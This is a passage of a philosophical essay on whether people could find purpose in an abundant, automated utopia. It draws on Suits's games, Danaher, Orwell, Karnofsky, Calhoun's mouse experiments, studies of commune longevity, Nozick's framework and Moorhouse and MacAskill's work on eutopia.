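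Hammerton also thinks many readers will wonder why they should care about such a remote problem. Bostrom answers that civilization may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that extreme cases help people find out what they value, much as a particle accelerator helps physicists study matter. Hammerton calls these excellent points but complains that Bostrom never returns to them. The second seems better, because imagining such a utopia, even if nobody ever builds one, separates the value of doing something from the value of getting it done, which ordinary life rarely does.

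### A utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave games a much larger role in *The Grasshopper* (1978). His hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants store food, and who defends his way of life as he starves. Suits defines a game by four elements, which golf illustrates:

1. A goal that one can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, this is to get a ball into a hole.
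2. Means that the rules allow, such as hitting the ball with a club.
3. Rules that forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in.
4. The players' willingness to accept these rules because they make the activity possible.

In short, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines supply whatever people want, nobody has emotional problems, and all knowledge is available on request. One man wants to build houses, although he could have one by wishing for it, and another wants to do scientific research, although computers already hold the answers. Both choose an inefficient method for the sake of using it, so Suits concludes that both are playing games. He thinks games would give people enough to strive for, and so make such a life worth living.

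Suits's conclusion does not cover everything people would do. Two friends who talk all evening, or a woman who listens to music, are doing something for its own sake, but they are not playing a game, because they have not chosen an inefficient way to reach some further goal. Suits is more convincing about effort, which Keynes and James thought comfortable people would lack. Where no effort is necessary, people can strive only if they accept obstacles they could avoid.

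An obstacle may give a person real purpose even if they can remove it at will, because removing it would not give them what they want. Someone who flies to the top of Everest by helicopter has reached the summit but has not climbed the mountain. If purpose is an aim that gives a person reasons to act and organizes their activity over time, a climber who trains for two years has a purpose.

Chess is an encouraging example. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and anyone can look up a better move on a phone, yet millions of people still study and play. Astral Codex Ten is less optimistic about sports, arguing that weightlifting contests would lose their suspense if scientists could predict from people's genes exactly how much they could lift after each year of perfect training. This is a good objection to some contests, but it matters less to people who want to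 experience lifting the weight or do it with friends.

The purpose that games provide is fragile, however. A farmer who stops caring about the harvest still has to work to eat, but a golfer who stops caring about golf has lost her only reason to practice. Team games provide a more lasting purpose, because a goalkeeper who stays home disappoints ten teammates, even though the match may be unnecessary.

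Suits himself had doubts. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper describes a vision in which people learn that everything they do is a game and decide that their lives are hardly worth living. The builder persuades himself that houses made by people are better than houses made by machines, and others begin to believe that their old problems need solving again. Utopia ends because its citizens, like many people in Wolf's view, want their work to matter apart from their wish to do it.

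### Danaher's virtual utopia

The philosopher John Danaher thinks people should accept this loss of usefulness. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that jobs already make many people's lives worse, so they should welcome machines that take over their work. People could merge with technology to keep up with machines and remain useful, but he prefers a future in which they give up trying to be useful and devote themselves to games and other virtual pursuits.

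Danaher uses "virtual" to describe activities with low or invented stakes, which people can pursue in a park as well as in a headset. He thinks such activities still allow people to develop skill, good character and friendship. A woman who learns to lose at chess without resentment has become more patient, even if nothing depended on the game. Much of Nozick's objection to the experience machine also doesn't apply to these activities, because the players know that they are playing, their efforts are their own, and their friends are real people.

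Danaher's utopia of games would not satisfy Metz, since a chess champion does not cure anyone or discover anything that people need. But players would still be useful to each other, because they would teach beginners, comfort people who had lost and organize the next tournament. Whether that is enough depends partly on how much one values making the world better, as opposed to living well in a world that is already good. People who think a life needs some effect on things of great importance will see a utopia of games as a loss, even if everyone in it is happy.

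### What evidence would bear on the question

Researchers could build on the refugee experiment by paying everyone the same amount and assigning them at random to four groups. One group would do useful work, a second would do identical work after learning that nobody would use the results, a third would spend the same hours on a demanding game, and a fourth would have no task. If usefulness matters, people doing useful work should report more purpose than those whose results go unused. If effort and company are enough, the game players should report as much purpose as the people doing useful work.

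The trial would need about 700 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.15 SD, about the gap between work and cash in the camps. It should last at least a year, because a new game may be absorbing for a month and dull after six months. Researchers should also ask about purpose directly, since an index of stress and life satisfaction could improve even if purpose did not.

We could learn more about purpose from studies of retirement if they recorded who still depends on each retiree. Suppose two people stop working at 62 with similar pensions, and one minds a grandchild every afternoon while the other has only hobbies. If both still had a sense of purpose ten years later, that would strongly suggest that people can have one without being needed. People who inherit enough in their twenties to live on would be an even better test, because they have no career to look back on. Keynes thought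 such people had mostly failed to use their leisure well, but he did not base this on a survey.

Researchers could also follow enthusiasts in a field where machines overtake people, and compare their sense of purpose before and after. Amateurs may lose little of it, since they were never the best, but professionals who hoped to discover something new may lose much more.

No experiment can fully reproduce deep redundancy, because participants know that people outside still need food, care and company, and that they could go and help. If participants found purpose in a pointless task, some of it might come from the wider world. If they found none, the result would be just as hard to interpret, since a game may feel like a waste of time mainly because there is something more important to do.

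## Whether an ideal society can be designed to give people purpose

Writers have described ideal societies for centuries, and some people have founded them, but few of the descriptions make readers want to live in one. If an author can plan for every need and life there still looks pointless, perhaps no plan can give people a purpose.

### Why described utopias sound dull

In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), George Orwell compared the Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, with the citizens of H. G. Wells's and William Morris's ideal societies. The Cratchits are convincingly happy at Christmas because for once they have enough to eat. Wells's citizens have no war, poverty, disease or overwork. Orwell wanted to abolish all of these too, but he doubted that anyone would want to live in Wells's world.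 He thought even Jonathan Swift had failed to imagine an appealing ideal society. The Houyhnhnms, the wise horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, never quarrel, but they feel no passion and seem almost glad to die.

Orwell suspected that people can imagine happiness only as relief from something bad. Overworked peasants pictured heaven as endless rest, and medieval people sang about spring because it brought fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. A utopia that makes the relief permanent removes the contrast that made it pleasant. Orwell compared utopia writers to a man with toothache who "thinks happiness consists in not having toothache". A model in which people's reference level adjusts to their circumstances gives the same result, since felt welfare settles at zero once a utopia stops improving.

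Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), puts more of the blame on the act of describing. He agrees that utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, but adds that they also sound uniform and alien. They sound uniform because a writer has to describe somebody's day, and any particular day appeals to only a few people. They sound alien because a description leaves out many things that people value in their own lives but could not easily name. His main example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. Each sentence of a summary sounded to him like an improvement on life today, but he pictured fake smiles and half-hearted tennis.

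A more abstract description avoids the uniformity but gives readers little to picture. When Karnofsky asked several hundred people online to rate different utopias, none averaged as much as 4 out of 5. In the most popular one, everybody was rich and could do anything that did not interfere with other people. A version built around government did very badly, although most respondents were on the political left.

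### Whether a dull description means a dull life

A description of a society is poor evidence of what living there would be like. Stories depend on trouble, so a happy week that most people would gladly live through makes a weak chapter. People also misjudge unfamiliar lives, as healthy people did when they imagined being on dialysis.

Karnofsky thinks that today's world could easily sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived 1,000 years ago. A medieval villager told about modern Sweden would learn that almost every child survives and hardly anyone goes hungry, but also that few people go to church and many old people live alone. He might well refuse to move there. He would be wrong to expect Swedes to rate their lives poorly, since their ratings are among the highest in the world. But he might be partly right to expect their lives to have less meaning, since Swedes report less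 of it than people in most countries in the Global Flourishing Study. Readers who dislike a utopia may therefore be noticing a real loss, even if they cannot tell how large it is or whether the gains outweigh it.

Some of what readers dislike comes from the society and some from the brevity of the description. Readers who dislike the collective child-rearing in *Walden Two*, its taboo on saying thank you or its counselors who supervise behavior are objecting to the society itself. The tennis sounds thin because the description is short, as a list of anyone's hobbies would if it left out the people they love and the things they hope to finish. William James's relief at leaving Chautauqua is better evidence than a reader's reaction to a novel, because he had been there.

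Orwell still thought reform was worthwhile. He wrote during the war, when thousands of men were dying in the Russian snow, and thought that making such things impossible was a good aim even if nobody could say what a peaceful world would be like. He regarded happiness as a by-product and human brotherhood as the real objective of socialism. Brotherhood is a promising aim for an ideal society because it does not depend on contrast with hardship. Friends can still matter to each other long after the danger that brought them together has passed.

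### Calhoun's mice

People who think abundance itself destroys purpose often cite an experiment on mice. In July 1968, the ethologist John B. Calhoun put four pairs of mice into a square pen, about 2.6 meters on each side, at the US National Institute of Mental Health. The pen had no predators, and its walls were too high to climb. *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* (Gwizdałła and Duś, 2026) reports that the feeders could have served about 9,500 mice and the water bottles about 6,150.

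| Time | Number of mice | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 8 | Four pairs enter the pen |
| Day 104 | More than 8 | The first litter arrives |
| Day 315 | 620 | Rapid growth ends |
| Day 560 | About 2,200 | The population peaks |
| Day 600 | Slightly below the peak | The last litter arrives |
| Fall 1972 | About 120 | The survivors no longer breed |
| Spring 1973 | 0 | The colony has died out |

As the pen filled, males attacked each other, and mothers abandoned or wounded their young. Some males withdrew completely. They ate, slept and groomed themselves but did not fight or mate, and Calhoun's team called them "the beautiful ones" because their coats had no scars. These males look very much like Nietzsche's last men, and Calhoun said of them that "their spirit has died" (quoted in Adams and Ramsden, 2017).

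But Calhoun's mice had plenty of everything except space. At the population's peak, each had about 30 square centimeters of floor, less than the area of a credit card, though they could also use the walls and nesting boxes. Calhoun blamed a lack of open roles rather than the abundance. He thought young mice found every role in the group filled and could not leave to look for one elsewhere. He also thought badly divided space causes more conflict than density itself.

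Calhoun's earlier work supports the view that plenty alone does not cause collapse. In 1947, he put five pregnant rats in a quarter-acre outdoor pen in Maryland that he calculated could hold 5,000. The population leveled off at about 150 and never exceeded 200 in the two years he watched it (Ramsden and Adams 2008, *Escaping the Laboratory*).

*Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* describes two partial repetitions of Calhoun's experiment by other researchers, and neither population collapsed. In 1966, Kessler started with 16 pairs from four different strains. His mice became even more crowded than Calhoun's, with less than 20 square centimeters each. Fewer females became pregnant and many pups died, but the population held steady, and the mice could breed again when Kessler moved them to less crowded quarters. They presumably had enough food in both places, so crowding explains their trouble breeding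 better than abundance does. In 1971, Hammock's main group settled at a low density, and its numbers recovered whenever she removed some of the mice.

Kessler's mice lived more tightly packed without dying out, which also suggests that crowding may not fully explain what went wrong in Calhoun's pen. Inbreeding may have contributed, since all 2,200 mice descended from four pairs, or an infection may have made them sterile. Calhoun could have checked by giving some of the last pups to healthy mothers in another colony, but he did not. The food may also have done harm in some of his other experiments. In *From Mice to Men* (Calhoun, 1973), he reports discovering that the feed in one series of rat studies contained four times the normal amount of vitamin A. Females on this feed were 55 percent less able to rear their young to weaning than females on the normal diet.

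Calhoun ran his mouse experiment only once. Gwizdałła and Duś simulated it on a computer and found that populations with the same starting conditions developed very differently, and some died out early. Out of thousands of runs, only a few tens came close to Calhoun's figures for day 315. The researchers programmed their simulated mice to breed less as the pen fills, so the simulation shows only that crowding could have caused the collapse Calhoun saw.

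The mice are weak evidence about people, whatever killed them. After Calhoun presented the results in London, the zoologist J. Z. Young advised him to be very cautious about applying them to humans. Calhoun replied that doctors already learn about human ulcers from stressed rats, and that anyone who thinks a principle stops at one species should have to prove it. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects all animal evidence, but people do seem to respond differently to crowding. When the psychologist Jonathan Freedman had people do tasks in crowded conditions, they showed few ill effects. Adams and Ramsden note that Pruitt-Igoe, a notorious public housing project in St. Louis, was about as densely populated as Park Lane, one of the most expensive streets in London. People can also build upward, have fewer children or move away.

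Calhoun's point about roles is the most relevant to purpose. If people lived to 120 and kept their positions for 80 years, the young might find every important post taken, however rich the society was. But unlike mice, people can create new roles, as when someone who cannot conduct the town's choir starts another one.

### Communes that lasted

People have also tried to live in ideal societies, mostly by choice. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared American communes founded between 1780 and 1860 and argued that the ones that lasted had ways of binding members to the group. Members gave up pleasures such as alcohol or sex, handed over their property and loosened their ties to the outside world. In return they got shared work and rituals, and a sense of belonging to something larger than themselves.

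Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested a related idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Every commune has to stop people from eating the food without doing the work. According to costly signaling theory, demanding rules such as celibacy and hours of prayer help because only committed people will follow them. Sosis and Bressler counted the rules and rituals that each commune imposed. Religious communes with more of them survived longer, but secular communes with more did not.

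Strict rules helped religious communes but not secular ones, which suggests that they did more than keep out freeloaders. Perhaps members need to believe in the sacrifice. A believer who gives up coffee because God requires it has a lasting reason, while a member of a secular commune may ask what good the ban does and leave if nobody has a convincing answer. If so, a designer cannot create commitment just by making life harder.

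Religion may matter less than this comparison suggests. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after adjusting for other differences. The number of members, land ownership and the commune's age did predict survival. Modern communes may differ from nineteenth-century ones, but earlier researchers had also mostly compared religious and secular groups without such adjustments.

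How long a commune lasts is also a poor measure of how much meaning it gives its members. It may last because they find their lives worthwhile, or because they have given it everything they own and cannot afford to leave. It may close because life there was empty, or because a landlord sold the farm, even if its members had found meaning there.

Surveying only current members would also not be enough. Suppose 100 people join a commune and 80 leave within five years. If the 20 who stayed rate their sense of purpose at 9 out of 10 and those who left rate theirs at 5, the average among current members is 9, but the average for everyone who joined is 5.8. Researchers would need to survey people when they joined and continue after they left. Even then, the results would apply to people who wanted to live in a commune, not to a whole population that had to live by one design.

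### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick thought that nobody should have to live by someone else's design. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that contains the experience machine, he names a long list of very different people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor, and asks whether one kind of life could really be best for all of them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

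1. People differ in what makes their lives go well, so no single community is best for everyone.
2. Human life is too complicated for anyone to work out the best communities in advance.
3. People can find better ones by founding communities, joining and leaving them, and copying what works.

Therefore the best society is a framework within which people can try out many utopias.

In Nozick's framework, a minimal state protects people from force, theft and fraud, and enforces contracts. Within those limits, a community can be as strict as its members like. Some could share all property, and others could live by religious law or ban machines, but none could force outsiders to join. The framework avoids the uniformity that Karnofsky complains about, and the most popular utopia in his survey resembled it. The framework also leaves people to decide for themselves what gives them purpose.

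People may choose the wrong community. A person can join one for its comfort at 25 and realize at 60 that nothing there was worth doing. Someone like Rogini, who has learned not to want much, may pick a community that expects her to go on wanting little. Defenders of Nozick's framework can answer that a central planner would make mistakes too, and would impose them on everyone. But this answer does not apply to children, who do not choose where they grow up. Nozick accepted that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, and a strict community may survive only by keeping them from learning.

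Even adults who know that they would be better off elsewhere may be unable to leave. Leaving makes sense, as far as a person's own welfare goes, only if

yearly gain × years left > cost of leaving

Suppose moving to another community would raise a woman's welfare by 1 point a year, but she would lose 15 points by giving up friends, savings and standing. At 30, with 50 years to live, she would gain 50 points, so she should move. At 70, with 12 years left, she should stay, although she would have been better off living elsewhere all along. If she adapted to most of the improvement and kept only a fifth of it, she would gain only 10 points by moving at 30, so she should stay at that age too. People can therefore stay in a community for a long time even if it isn't good for them.

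Kanter found that handing over property and cutting outside ties bind members to a commune, but these sacrifices also make it harder to leave. The communities that give people the strongest sense of purpose may therefore be the hardest to get out of. The state could require communities to repay part of what departing members contributed. Staying would then be a freer choice, but the repayments could bankrupt a poor commune, and members who can recover some of their money may commit themselves less.

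Another limit is that people can choose only a community that others are willing to form with them. If one person in a million wants a certain way of life, there are about 8,000 such people in the world but only ten in a country of ten million. A community of 500 would therefore need members from many countries. Abundance helps by making travel affordable, but only if governments let people in.

Communities with different rules also have to live near each other. Calhoun trained one group of rats to drink in pairs, by unlocking the water only when two stood side by side, and another group to drink alone. A rat from the second group learned to climb into the first group's pen. Whenever it drank, a resident came to stand beside it, as the group had learned to do, and the visitor dragged the resident away and wounded it. The residents never fought back, and half of them died. Rats are again a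 poor guide to people, but the case shows how habits that serve a group well among its members can leave it helpless against an outsider. Nozick's state exists partly to prevent such attacks, so even a world of free communities needs some shared rules.

### How abundance can still fall short

Freedom to choose would not make a society good if most people chose something bad for others. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even an abundant future could contain a moral catastrophe. They define "eutopia" as a future close to the best one people could achieve. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the paper, they compare reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew are more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, if they navigate well, or if they can send out small boats to look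 for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the island is small, meaning that only a narrow range of possible futures would be close to the best.

People can do serious wrong without noticing. Slave owners often thought of themselves as decent people. A future society could likewise be rich, free and satisfied while causing enormous suffering to animals, and a survey of its citizens would not reveal the problem.

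Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider whether the value of a future is the product of several factors, in which case one bad failing can ruin it. The table illustrates this with invented scores from 0 to 1 for two societies.

| Factor | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wealth | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Freedom | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Friendship | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Purpose | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.82 |
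| Product | 0.59 | 0.10 |

If the value of a society is the average of these factors, B is nearly as good as A, and its citizens' lack of purpose is a modest flaw. If it is the product, B is six times worse, although it is perfect in every other respect. Defenders of the meaning view who think nothing can make up for an empty life are close to the second position. But multiplying has implausible results too. If it applied to single lives, a poet in very poor health would have a nearly worthless life, however good her friendships and work were. Neither rule allows for the possibility that some shortfalls can be made up for while others may not be.

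How far an abundant future falls short also depends on which moral view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view fussy if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by its standards. Suppose that the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of good lives, without limit. A society that uses a hundredth of its resources to support such lives then achieves about a hundredth of the value it could. Someone who thinks it is enough for everyone alive to have a good life will not see this as a failure.

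A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth only a tiny fraction of the best possible one need not be barren. Today's world without any of its harm and pain might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, yet few people would call it hollow.

The argument also gives more reason for hope about purpose than about the future. If a rich and comfortable society could still be making terrible mistakes, its citizens would have the important task of finding and correcting them. If eutopia is as hard to reach as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, reformers like Mill will not run out of work just because everyone has enough.

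### What a design can supply

A designer can supply much of what people need to look for a purpose. People need enough money and good enough health to think about more than their next meal, free time to try things, and knowledge of how others live. They also need the right to leave their community and enough money to do so. Membership can be voluntary, and a town can have workshops, sports fields and halls where people come to rely on each other.

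No design for a society can make people care about what it offers them. A town can build a rehearsal room and pay a conductor, but the choir will fail unless the singers love the music or each other. People cannot become interested in something at will, as Wolf pointed out, and a government is even less able to make them interested. A government that tried would have to supervise its citizens, like the counselors in *Walden Two*, or alter their minds, as the gods did with Sisyphus.

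A designer can, however, avoid taking purposes away. Suppose a city plans to replace the volunteers who bring meals to old people with machines that deliver them faster and more reliably. The volunteers would lose a purpose, and the old people would lose their visitors. The city could instead use the machines to cook and leave the visits to the volunteers. This is better than preserving a useless job for the workers' sake, because they would soon realize that nobody needed it. The visits matter regardless of the city's plan, because lonely people want to see someone who has chosen to come.

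The founders of an ideal society have the purpose of building it, which they cannot easily pass on to their children. The children inherit the finished society and may find that every important decision has already been made. A constitution that lets each generation rewrite the rules would give them some of the same work, but they might undo what their parents got right.
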